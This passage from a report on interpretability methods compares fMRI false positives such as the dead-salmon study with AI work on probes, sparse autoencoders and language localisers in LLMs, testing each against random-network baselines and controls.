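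Such errors matter less for the finding that FG4 contains several functional regions, because three different regions each had more than three quarters of their surface there. But an atlas may fit some groups less well than others. *Neurodiversity in the brain* reports that face regions lay farther from their expected positions, and varied more, in autistic adults than in other adults.

Oishi and colleagues avoided the problem in macaques by staining the brains of the animals they had scanned. Macaques have no fusiform gyrus, so testing FG2 and FG4 the same way would require human donors who had a localiser scan while alive.

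## False findings: a dead salmon in the scanner and an untrained language model

So far, this report has compared scans with tissue on the assumption that the scanner recorded a real response. But an fMRI analysis can show activity where there is none, as four psychologists demonstrated in 2009 by scanning a dead Atlantic salmon.

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues ran an ordinary brain-scanning experiment on a dead salmon. They showed it 15 photographs of people in social situations, each for ten seconds followed by twelve seconds of rest, and asked it what emotion the person in each photograph was feeling. They then compared the signal in each voxel during the photographs with the signal at rest. A voxel counted as active if chance alone would produce so large a difference less than one time in a thousand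 (p < 0.001). Sixteen of the 8,064 voxels passed, and a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres lay inside the brain cavity. When the team corrected for the number of voxels tested, no active voxels remained, even when they relaxed the limit from the usual 5% to 25%.

### Correcting for 130,000 tests

A typical fMRI volume contains about 130,000 voxels. If none of them responds to the task and the tests are independent, a threshold of 0.001 will still mark about 130 voxels as active (130,000 × 0.001). The chance of marking none is 0.999 to the power of 130,000, or less than one in 10⁵⁶.

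The same calculation gives about eight false voxels for the salmon, half the number that Bennett and colleagues found. But the tests were not independent, because the team had smoothed the images, which blends neighbouring voxels and makes false positives appear in groups. They also did not correct for the similarity between successive images, which can make a chance fluctuation look more significant than it is.

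Under the Bonferroni correction, keeping the error rate at 5% across 130,000 voxels means counting a voxel as active only if its p-value is below 0.05 / 130,000, or about 0.0000004. The expected number of voxels wrongly counted as active falls from 130 to 0.05, so about 95% of scans with no real activity will show no active voxels. The statistical test for cortical borders uses the same correction.

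False-discovery-rate (FDR) correction limits the proportion of false results among those reported. In the standard procedure, a researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with (k / 130,000) × 0.05. The researcher then finds the largest k for which the p-value is within this limit, and accepts the first k voxels. In pure noise, the 130th smallest p-value will be close to 0.001, but its limit is 0.00005, so the 130 false voxels normally disappear, as they do under Bonferroni.

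The two methods give different results when some of the activity is real. Suppose that 2,000 of the 130,000 voxels respond so strongly that all their p-values are far below 0.0008. The FDR cutoff is then about 0.0008, and the researcher reports about 2,104 voxels, of which 104 are false. The Bonferroni correction would still produce almost no false voxels, but it would exclude every real one with a p-value above 0.0000004.

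Bennett, Wolford and Miller, in *The principled control of false positives in neuroimaging*, measured this drawback in a simulated image of 10,000 pixels, 2,500 of which contained a real signal. The counts below are calculated from the detection rates they report, except for the 375, which is the number expected by chance.

| Method | Real pixels found | False pixels |
|---|---|---|
| No correction, p < 0.05 | 2,000 | about 375 |
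| Bonferroni | 400 | 0 |
| FDR at 5% | 1,350 | about 70 |

Some researchers resisted correction partly because it can remove real signal. In six major journals, 25% to 30% of the fMRI articles from 2008 used uncorrected thresholds. The salmon study later won an Ig Nobel Prize, an award for research that makes people laugh and then think, according to Improbable Research's *Statistics lessons from a dead salmon* (2025).

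### Errors that remain after correction

A correction works only if its assumptions about the noise are right. Many fMRI researchers test clusters of voxels instead of single ones. They keep all voxels with p-values below a lenient threshold, then test whether any connected group is larger than chance would produce. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, checked this method on scans of resting people. They analysed the scans as if the people had been performing a task, so any task effect they found had to be false.

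After three million such group analyses, they concluded that the standard cluster tests were invalid. With a first threshold of 0.01, the tests found a false effect in 50% or more of analyses instead of the intended 5%. The tests assumed that the similarity between voxels falls off with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans the similarity extends further, so noise forms larger clusters than the tests account for. A permutation test, which estimates what would occur by chance by repeatedly rearranging the data, produced false effects at close to the intended rate.

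*Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* replies that cluster tests fail only when the first threshold is too lenient. Nichols's own account in *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), on the NISOx blog, partly supports this. Error rates were much lower at a first threshold of 0.001, but still nearly always above 5%. Nichols also regretted that the original article had seemed to call 40,000 studies into question. He roughly estimated that 3,500 papers had used the worst version of the test and that another 13,000 had made no correction.

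Researchers who all correct for multiple tests can still disagree. For *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2020), 70 teams received the same scans of 108 people making decisions about risk. Each team tested nine hypotheses about activity in particular regions, using a threshold corrected for the whole brain. No two teams analysed the data in the same way. 84% of the teams reported an effect for one hypothesis, between 21% and 37% did for each of five others, and 6% did for each of the remaining three.

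On average, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority. The statistical maps behind the answers were more alike than the answers, and pooling the maps produced a significant consensus on where activity lay. This suggests that many disagreements came from turning similar maps into yes-or-no answers. But nobody knew the correct answers, so the consensus may include errors that most teams shared.

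### Sentiment in an untrained network

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) that interpretability research has a similar problem. They used an untrained version of BERT, a widely studied language model, in place of the fish. All its parameters were random numbers, so it had learned nothing about language.

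They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through this network and averaged the activations over the words in each sentence. They then calculated the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Several components correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. A probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a label from activations, also did better than guessing on sentences it had not been trained on.

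The correlations may be partly due to chance, since the researchers compared many components with the same labels. Chance is less likely to explain the probe's success on held-out sentences. That success may arise because a random network still converts each word into numbers in a consistent way. Suppose it assigns "wonderful" the values (2, −1) and "dreadful" the values (−1, 2). These numbers are arbitrary, but a probe that subtracts the second from the first gets 3 for "wonderful" and −3 for "dreadful". The probe can therefore learn from labelled reviews which words are favourable, even if the network doesn't represent favourableness.

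Comparing a probe with random guessing is therefore too weak a test. Méloux and colleagues propose comparing the trained network with randomised copies of itself. They apply the same method to each copy and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that do at least as well) / (number of copies + 1).

They applied this test to a trained BERT with 20 random copies:

| Property | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with random copies |
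|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | Every layer does better than guessing | No layer is distinguishable |
| Parts of speech | Accuracy highest in the middle layers | Only the middle layers do better |

A trained BERT may still represent sentiment despite this result. Counting favourable and unfavourable words predicts sentiment fairly well, which leaves less room for a trained network to improve on a random one. The test is also coarse because it uses only 20 random copies. The lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the result is not significant at the 5% level if even one random copy matches the trained network.

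Testing several layers also raises the problem of multiple comparisons again. A Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers would require a p-value of about 0.004, which can't be reached with fewer than 239 random copies. The result for parts of speech would be more convincing with that many copies, although it agrees with earlier work that found such information mainly in the middle layers.

A third experiment shows that the test can support a positive finding. Researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's activations for the place names. This time the random copies kept the trained model's embeddings, the numbers that represent each word on entry to the network. The embeddings alone contained geographical information, but the final layers of the trained model contained significantly more than those of the random copies.

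### Readable features from random weights

A probe tests for a property the researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. It needs no labels, so it might be less likely to find what the researcher expects. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

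They trained SAEs on the trained models and on three random versions of them. The first version used the model's weights from before training. The second replaced all the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread, and the third did the same but kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they also fed the trained model random numbers instead of its usual embeddings, with fresh numbers each time a word appeared, so that words had no consistent identity.

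Heap and colleagues trained each SAE on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and then sampled 100 of its directions. For each direction, a large language model read passages that activated it and described what they had in common. The same model then read passages with certain tokens marked and judged, from the description alone, whether the marked tokens activated the direction. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

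In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random was wider in the smallest models. The SAEs also often reconstructed the activations of trained and random models with similar accuracy. Training the SAEs on ten times as much data gave similar results in the two model sizes where the researchers tried it.

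The directions differed more than their scores did. One direction from a random network responded to the letters "lat" in a *Los Angeles Times* web address, in "superlativeness" and in the surname Dovlatov. Another responded to "Stark" in both Starkville, Mississippi, and the fictional character Tony Stark. The language model described the second direction as representing people or entities with authority over something, which is a plausible abstract concept but wrong.

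Heap and colleagues measured this difference by calculating the entropy of each direction's activation across tokens, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the activation that falls on token i. A direction that responds only to "small" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones, where directions with higher entropy usually had worse descriptions. Directions that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well appeared only in trained models.

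Entropy is only a rough measure of abstraction, since a direction can respond to many unrelated tokens. But the result shows that an average score can hide a real difference between trained and random networks. Sampling 100 directions makes this more likely, because an SAE on the largest model has about 262,000. The sample gives a fair average but may include few of the most abstract directions.

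Other methods separate trained from random networks more clearly. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for features in a model's own units, without an SAE. In random versions of two models, none of 175 features reached the required score of 0.75. In the random version of a third model, 11 did. However, a separate search of that random model without labels found only one candidate feature, and the tokens that activated it had no common meaning. Average scores were 0.60 to 0.68 in the random models and 0.76 to 0.84 in the trained ones.

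*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses trained language models but freezes some of the SAE's own weights at random values. When a probe could use the five most useful directions at once, these SAEs performed only 3% to 8% worse than ordinary ones. This casts doubt on how much the SAE's training contributes, not on whether the language model has learned anything.

### Real structure in the input

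Heap and colleagues raise the possibility that the features SAEs find in a random network are not false. Any one word or idea appears in only a small share of passages, and a random network may pass on this real structure in the text.

In the simplest case, a single random layer multiplies its input by a matrix W. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z lists which features are present and each column of D is the direction of one feature. The output is Wx = (WD)z, so the layer changes the directions but leaves z unchanged. For example, if the word "small" adds (1, 0) to the input and W has the rows (2, −1) and (1, 1), then "small" adds (2, 1) to the output. An SAE could find the new direction as easily as the old one.

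Real networks also contain non-linear steps, and Heap and colleagues found that these may add apparent structure. They passed artificial data through a small random network. Inputs built from a few active directions produced outputs that were only slightly easier to describe in that way than the outputs from plain noise. They do not decide which effect matters more in language models. But the control scored near chance once words lost their consistent identity, so the part of the structure that a language model can describe seems to depend on the input.

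The objection is therefore largely right, and it exposes a flaw in the comparison with the salmon. No information about the photographs reached the fish's brain, whereas the text does pass through the random network. The network's activations do contain a direction that responds to "Stark", but a researcher would be wrong to treat it as evidence of something the network has learned or uses.

A random network therefore tests only whether training contributed to a result. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with brain recordings, describes random-weight models as a way to measure what training adds beyond the architecture, the division of text into tokens and the fitted probe. A feature that appears just as strongly in a random network can still matter, because the trained model may use information that was already available in its input. To find out whether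 it does, a researcher would need to change the feature in the trained model and observe the output.

### Explanations that fit equally well

Changing the network does not always settle the question either. For example, two invented networks must output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. In both, units 1 and 2 each calculate the right answer. Network A copies its output from unit 1 and ignores unit 2, while Network B outputs 1 if either unit is 1.

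| Inputs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output of A and B | A with unit 1 off | B with unit 1 off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four rows cover every possible input, and the two networks' recorded activations and outputs are identical in all of them. A researcher who only records activity therefore couldn't tell which network it was, however many times they repeated the experiment. This is the identifiability problem that Joshi and colleagues describe. A model is identifiable if different values of its unknowns always predict different data, that is, if θ ≠ θ′ implies P_θ ≠ P_θ′. Here θ would be the wiring and P_θ the distribution of the recordings.

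Switching off unit 1 distinguishes A from B, but it doesn't show which unit produces the answer in B. Either unit is sufficient without the other, so two incompatible explanations, each naming a single unit, pass the same test. Méloux and colleagues point out that in this kind of experiment the effect of switching off a unit has a definite value, but it does not follow that the function is located in unit 1.

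Such ambiguity also occurs in networks not designed to show it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and several interpretations of a single circuit. Different algorithms also passed tests in which the researchers changed the network's internal values, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

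Exhaustive searches of this kind are impossible in a large language model, so the study does not show how many competing explanations such a model would have. Larger networks have more room for duplicate mechanisms, but they also perform many tasks, and fewer explanations would account for all of them. Some competing explanations may also be harmless, for instance if they describe the same calculation in different coordinates.

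Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues suggest that before looking for an explanation, researchers state which questions it must answer, what form it may take and how they will count its errors. They could then check whether a single explanation has the lowest error. In network B, for example, a researcher who allows explanations with two units and requires them to predict the effect of every combination of switches will reject both single-unit explanations. The remaining explanation is that either unit is enough.

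The salmon problem was much easier to solve because the active voxels came from noise, which would have been different in a second scan. With independent tests at p < 0.001, an average of only about 0.008 voxels out of 8,064 would pass in both scans by chance. The probe on the random BERT, however, should succeed again on new reviews because they will contain the same words, and correcting for the number of tests would not change that. A comparison with random networks can reveal this error, but it cannot show which of the two single-unit explanations of network B is correct, since both are equally accurate on all the data that the network can produce.

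## A brain-imaging localiser applied to language models

The human language localiser compares responses to sentences with responses to lists of non-words. Researchers can make the same comparison in a language model, where they can record every unit exactly and then switch off the ones they select. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues did this in *The LLM Language Network* (2025) and concluded that language models contain specialised language units, much as the brain contains a language network.

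### From sentences to a set of units

AlKhamissi and colleagues selected units in 18 models and tested the effect of removing them in ten, the largest with 13 billion parameters.

1. They took 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words from the human localiser. They cut each to at most 12 tokens, so that the two kinds of input had similar lengths.
2. They ran each one through the model and recorded the output of every Transformer block (one of the stacked stages that make up the model) at the last token.
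3. For each unit, they compared the size of its activation for sentences with its size for non-words, using Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads.
4. They ranked the units by their t-values and kept the top 1%.
5. They set these units to zero and tested the model's language abilities. For comparison, they did the same with equal numbers of units drawn at random from the rest of the model, in three separate draws.

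The statistic in the third step is t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240), where m₁ and m₂ are the average activation sizes for sentences and non-words, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. A unit that averages 1.0 for sentences and 0.8 for non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each, has a t-value of 4.4.

The language tests were SyntaxGym and BLiMP, which mainly test grammar, and GLUE, a broader set of comprehension tasks. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, and a model passes an item if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability than the unacceptable one. Removing the 0.125% of units with the highest t-values lowered performance with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.8, which is conventionally considered large. Removing random units had an effect size of 0.1.

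Removing the 1% of units selected by the localiser left the models unable to continue "The quick brown fox". Mistral-7B repeated "fool" several times, but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when random units were removed instead.

The selected units also responded to new stimuli somewhat like human language regions, and more strongly to ordinary language than to equations or computer code. Small sets of them predicted brain activity during reading better than random sets of the same size. This advantage was no longer significant in either of two brain datasets when the sets contained 0.5% of the model's units, or 1%, which was the full selection.

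### Selection by fixed share

LLaMA-3-8B has 32 blocks of 4,096 units each, or 131,072 units in total. The procedure selects 1% of these, so it will return 1,310 units for any contrast, even if the model's weights are random. If no unit responded differently to sentences and non-words, about 1% of units would still have a t-value above 2.3 by chance, and the procedure would label them the "language network".

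The size of the set is just as uninformative when a language system does exist. The table shows the best possible result for three hypothetical models of this size.

| Units in the true language system | Units returned | True units found | Other units returned | True units missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,310 | 0 | 1,310 | 0 |
| 200 | 1,310 | 200 | 1,110 | 0 |
| 6,554 (5% of the model) | 1,310 | 1,310 | 0 | 5,244 |

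A Bonferroni correction for 131,072 tests requires a t-value of about 5, which would usually avoid the error in the first row. AlKhamissi and colleagues used a corrected threshold to measure how selectivity varied across layers, but they chose which units to remove by taking a top percentage.

Even with a corrected threshold, the comparison would show only that units respond differently to sentences and non-words. The two differ in familiarity, meaning and predictability, and many units in a trained model may respond to these differences without having any special role in language.

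Brain localisers can have the same weakness. The 10% rule that Marvi and colleagues use also always selects some voxels, although they then check those voxels in held-out data, as AlKhamissi and colleagues checked their units with new stimuli. But the claim that the selected units in a language model form a language system rests mainly on what happens when researchers remove them.

### Damage that may not be specific to language

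A few units in a language model can have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and storing these values less precisely can ruin the model's performance. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) argues that a localiser based on activation differences tends to select these units because their activations are large in general. In that case, the model would have produced gibberish because AlKhamissi and colleagues had broken it, and the gibberish would not be evidence that they had found its language system.

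The t-test gives some protection against this. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 would multiply both the difference between sentences and non-words and the spread by 20, so t would not change. The unit in the earlier example would average 20 and 16 with a standard deviation of 10, and its t-value would still be 4.4. An outlier must therefore respond consistently to the contrast to be selected.

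The localiser may select some outlier units, since sentences and non-words differ in so many ways, and removing these could do far more damage than removing ordinary units. The random control would rarely expose this problem because it would rarely remove an outlier. If a model had ten outliers, a random 1% of its units would include at least one only about one time in ten.

Setting a unit to zero can also cause damage unrelated to what the unit represents. If a unit's activation stays near 40 whatever the input, it carries almost no information, but later layers have adapted to receiving 40 and may malfunction when they receive 0. Mean ablation, which replaces each activation with its average, would leave this unit almost unchanged. Hanna and colleagues prefer activation patching, which replaces a unit's activation with its value on another real input, because even a set of averages may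 be a combination the model never encounters.

They also point out that ablation can show that units are necessary for a task but not that they are sufficient. Removing part of a mechanism may be enough to stop it working, so a large drop in performance does not mean that the researchers have found all of it.

AlKhamissi and colleagues last revised their preprint in February 2025, before this objection appeared, and do not seem to have replied to it directly. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a reply, and shares one author, Greta Tuckute, with the original study. For each of the 67 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared grammatical sentences with ungrammatical versions in seven models and selected the top 1% of units. Selections made separately from two halves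 of the sentences shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon.

To test whether outliers were responsible, they took only the grammatical sentences, labelled half of them "ungrammatical" and repeated the selection. The overlap fell to 1.03%, about what two random selections of 1% would share. Units selected only for the size of their activations would have been selected in both halves again. This is good evidence that size alone does not determine the selection, but it does not exclude outliers that respond to grammar or to the difference between sentences and non-words.

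Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy on held-out sentences by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 for random units. Replacing activations with their mean values also lowered accuracy more for the selected units than for random ones, so the effect did not depend entirely on using zeros. The average drop ranged from 0.76 points in DeepSeek to 20.91 in Gemma. One unit in Gemma was selected for 52 of the 67 phenomena, which makes it an obvious candidate to check for outlier behaviour.

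Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no significant relationship between how consistently the localiser selected the same units for a phenomenon and how much removing them hurt performance, so repeatability was not a guide to causal importance. The overlaps between phenomena do suggest some organisation by function. Different kinds of agreement, such as between subject and verb or between determiner and noun, shared 15% to 23% of their units, while agreement and other phenomena shared only 6% to 8%.

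### Arithmetic and theory of mind

To show that a system is specialised for language, researchers must also show that other abilities survive its removal. Some people with damage to their language regions can still do arithmetic and reason about other people's beliefs. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that they found no such separation in language models, because a model that cannot understand its input cannot perform any task given in words. In a news item from EPFL, a Swiss university involved in the study, the researchers compared the damaged models to stroke patients but said they had not tested whether other abilities remained intact.

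The researchers also tried two other localisers from brain research on ten models. The first compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic to find a counterpart of the brain's general-purpose network. The second, for theory of mind (the ability to reason about what others believe or want), compared ten stories about a person's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph or record. Removing the selected units had the expected effect in only three models for arithmetic and four for theory of mind.

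*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) repeated these tests on 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. It compared the effect of removing the top 1% of units with that of removing 15 random draws and of removing the units with the lowest activation. Removing the top units did not do significantly more damage than both controls on any of the six benchmarks. On a set of mathematics problems, removing the low-activation units did significantly more damage than removing the top ones. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, the units from the arithmetic localiser mattered more than those from the theory-of-mind localiser.

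These results are strong evidence against the two localisers, but weaker evidence against the idea that the models have specialised units. With ten stories of each kind, differences could easily arise by chance. Jamaa and colleagues suggest using a wider range of stimuli and recording inside the blocks as well as at their outputs.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) made a larger attempt in *On Emergent Social World Models*, using GPT-5 to generate 1,400 new stimuli modelled on brain-imaging experiments. The stimuli covered false beliefs, economic games, moral intentions and communication. They also changed the selection rule so that a unit had to pass a significance test corrected for multiple comparisons, and 1% was only an upper limit on the share of units selected. They then removed the selected units from 20 models and compared the damage with the effect of removing the same number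 of the least selective units.

Removing the selected units lowered performance on theory of mind and on pragmatics, the understanding of what a speaker means beyond the literal words. In the researchers' statistical model, the effects were 0.25 and 0.30, only 0.06 and 0.07 larger than those of the control, which removed the least selective units. The control therefore did about three quarters as much damage.

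The extra damage came mainly from removing the units selected with the false-belief and economic-game stimuli. The responses of units selected with the moral-intention stimuli replicated in at least nine of ten tests on held-out stimuli, yet removing these units was not credibly worse than removing the controls. Removing the false-belief and game units also impaired the tracking of objects through a story. These units may therefore support a more general ability that theory-of-mind tasks require.

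### Choosing units by their effect on the answer

A unit can respond strongly to a contrast without influencing the answer. Suppose that changing "the key" to "the keys" raises one unit's activation by 2, and that each point of activation favours "are" over "is" by 0.1. The unit's estimated effect is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. If another unit changes by only 0.5 but each point has an effect of 1, its estimated effect is 0.5. A ranking by activation difference would put the first unit ahead, but attribution patching ranks units by estimated effect and would put the second ahead.

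Hanna and colleagues applied a refined version of attribution patching to the connections between a model's components. In five models, they looked for the circuits behind five tasks of linguistic form, such as subject–verb agreement, and five functional tasks, such as naming a country's capital. They accepted a circuit only if it preserved at least 85% of the model's performance when they replaced everything outside it with activations from an altered input. They measured this as

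F = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀),

where m is the intact model's score, m₀ its score on the altered input and m_C its score with only the circuit left intact. Suppose that after "The keys on the cabinet" a model gives plural verbs 0.8 more probability than singular ones, and that after "The key on the cabinet" this difference is −0.7. If the circuit alone gives 0.6, F is 1.3/1.5, or 0.87, which is just enough. This test addresses sufficiency, which AlKhamissi and colleagues did not test.

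The circuits did not form one language network. Hanna and colleagues measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number found in either. The median was 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal task and a functional one. For two circuits of 100 connections each, these medians correspond to about 26 and 20 shared connections. However, circuits for formal tasks performed other formal tasks better than they performed functional ones, so they may share some mechanisms despite the low overlap.

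Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found a clearer division in six larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They applied attribution patching to individual neurons in 46 tasks and kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. Tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and tasks from different domains shared 3.0%. They then replaced the neurons' activations with those from the alternative version of each problem and measured the loss of accuracy on other tasks.

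| Domain of the selected neurons | Average loss on other tasks in the domain | Average loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

These results provide the separation between language and other abilities that was missing from the original study. They also make it less likely that the damage came from outlier units that all the abilities depend on, because ablating those would have affected all four domains. Han and colleagues obtained similar results with zero and mean ablation, and when ablating anywhere from 0.05% to 5% of units. In GPT-2, an older model that could not do the reasoning tasks, the same analysis separated language from reasoning but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

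The two studies, however, intervened on different parts of their models. AlKhamissi and colleagues zeroed parts of each block's output, which carries all the information that reaches later blocks. Han and colleagues changed neurons inside the blocks, and their language tasks mostly required a choice between two forms, such as "is" and "are". A model can lose the ability to make such choices and still process a question well enough to answer it. The "language neurons" of 2026 may therefore have a narrower function than the "language network" of 2025.

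### Chinese and English in 17 models

Most of these studies ranked units in one way. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) examined how much such choices affect the results. They tested 17 models from five families (Qwen, Llama, Phi, Mistral and Gemma), with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They audited four reported parallels between brains and language models, three of which concern concepts, numbers and geography.

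Wu and colleagues set four requirements for the audit. Researchers had to select units, directions and settings on one part of the data and test them on another. They had to make interventions comparable in strength across models and show that an effect was specific to its target. They also had to compare each result with a null and report its uncertainty.

The fourth parallel was the idea that a model has separate units for different languages. Wu and colleagues used 44 matched sentences in Chinese and English, 32 for selecting neurons and 12 for testing. They ranked neurons by the size of a × ∂L/∂a, where a is the neuron's activation and L is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the neuron were set to zero. They then zeroed the top neurons for one language and measured the rise in loss on both languages.

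Removing the Chinese-selective neurons hurt performance on Chinese significantly more than on English in all 17 models, but removing the English-selective neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five. In one example from Llama-3.1-8B, removing the Chinese-selective neurons made the tokens of a Chinese sentence harder to predict by an average of 10.7 nats (a logarithmic unit of surprise), compared with 0.5 nats for an English sentence.

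This asymmetry could appear even if models have special units for both languages, because any serious damage may harm Chinese more than English. In the invented example below, removing either set of neurons takes an extra 4 points from that set's own language, plus an extra 3 points from Chinese in both cases.

| Neurons removed | Rise in Chinese loss | Rise in English loss | Extra damage to the neurons' own language |
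|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-selective | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| English-selective | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The two sets are equally specialised, but the effect for English is small enough for noise to hide it. The general vulnerability of Chinese raises one figure in the last column by 3 and lowers the other by 3, so adding the two figures cancels it. Wu and colleagues calculated this sum for the real models, and it was significantly positive in all 17. This is better evidence for some language-specific structure than the result for either language alone.

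The asymmetry also depended on how the neurons were ranked. In nine of the models, Wu and colleagues also selected neurons by the difference in their activation between the languages, which is closer to the brain localiser. Each language's effect was then significant in seven of the nine. By these counts the asymmetry disappeared, although they describe the result as a reversal. A researcher who had used only one ranking could have drawn the wrong conclusion about English. The test sets had only 12 sentences per language, and Wu and colleagues say that larger sets and mean ablation would strengthen the results.

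### Units without neighbours

A brain localiser provides spatial evidence that all these experiments lack. Nearby neurons in the cortex tend to respond alike, possibly because short connections save space and energy, so voxels that respond to language form patches. A patch in roughly the expected place is therefore less likely to be due to chance than scattered voxels are. On a grid of 28 by 28 independent units, eight chosen at random would form a solid block of two by four about four times in 10¹⁶. Clusters in fMRI are weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, because noise in neighbouring voxels is also similar.

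The units in an ordinary language model have no neighbours in this sense. Their numbering is arbitrary, and a programmer could shuffle the units within a layer, along with their connections, without changing any output. The positions of 1,310 selected units within their layers therefore cannot support or undermine the claim that the units belong together.

Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, trained a small language model in which units do have positions. They placed the 784 units of each layer on a 28 by 28 grid and added a spatial term to the usual training objective of predicting the next word. For each layer, the term is

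SL = ½ (1 − corr(r, d)),

where r lists how strongly the activations of each pair of units correlate, and d lists the inverse of the distance between them. Suppose that three units stand in a row, one step apart. The inverse distances are 1, 1 and 0.5, with the last for the two end units. If the correlations between their activations are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, they follow the distances perfectly and SL is 0. If they are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8, SL is 1, and training pushes the model to change them. To save computation, Rathi and colleagues applied the term to a few small neighbourhoods at a time.

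Rathi and colleagues then ran the language localiser, selecting units by a corrected significance threshold instead of taking a fixed share, and found several clusters of language-selective units. Verbs and nouns also activated different clusters. They measured the clustering with Moran's I, which is close to 0 when neighbours are unrelated and close to 1 when they are very similar. They then repeated the measurement on activations blurred to imitate the blurring in fMRI.

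| | Clustering of verb and noun responses | After simulated fMRI blurring |
|---|---|---|
| TopoLM | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Same model trained without the spatial term | 0.11 | 0.60 |

The value for human fMRI data was 0.96. In the second row, blurring alone produced considerable clustering in a model whose layout was almost meaningless, which is a reason for caution about fMRI data.

The clusters in TopoLM are not independent evidence of a language system either, since the training objective required neighbouring units to respond alike, but the objective did not specify which words should form clusters. The model separated verbs from nouns strongly for concrete words (0.80) and weakly for abstract ones (0.23), in line with an earlier brain-imaging study. It scored five points lower on BLiMP than the model without the spatial term, but three points higher on GLUE.

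TopoLM has a separate map for each layer, whereas the cortex is a continuous sheet. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026) puts all the layers of a model that processes images, sound and text on one sheet. Localisers for language, arithmetic and theory of mind each identified a selective network there. The difference between conditions was 1.39 standard deviations for language, 0.54 for arithmetic and only 0.15 for theory of mind, though all three were highly significant. The weak result for theory of mind matches researchers' difficulty locating it in ordinary models. In the model's visual regions, a version trained without the spatial term reproduced human response profiles about equally well, so a unit can respond like part of a brain region without neighbours that do the same.

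## Neurons named from the inputs that activate them

With a localiser, researchers choose a contrast and look for units that respond to it. Interpretability researchers often start with a neuron instead. They run a large dataset through the network, collect the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly and name it after whatever those inputs have in common. If the top ten images all show dogs, they call it a dog neuron. The procedure is easy to run and can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for, but the name is based on a small fraction of the neuron's responses, 0.005% if researchers use the top ten from a dataset of 200,000 sentences.

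### Automating the labels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the researcher's judgment with a score. They studied image-recognition networks, in which each unit produces a map of activations, with one value for each position in the image. They collected images with labels for objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly down to the single pixel. For each unit, they marked the positions where its activation was in the top 0.5% for the whole dataset. They then compared the marked area with the area showing each concept:

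IoU = (area that is both marked and shows the concept) / (area that is marked, shows the concept, or both)

IoU stands for intersection over union. The unit received the label of the concept with the highest IoU, provided that this exceeded 0.04.

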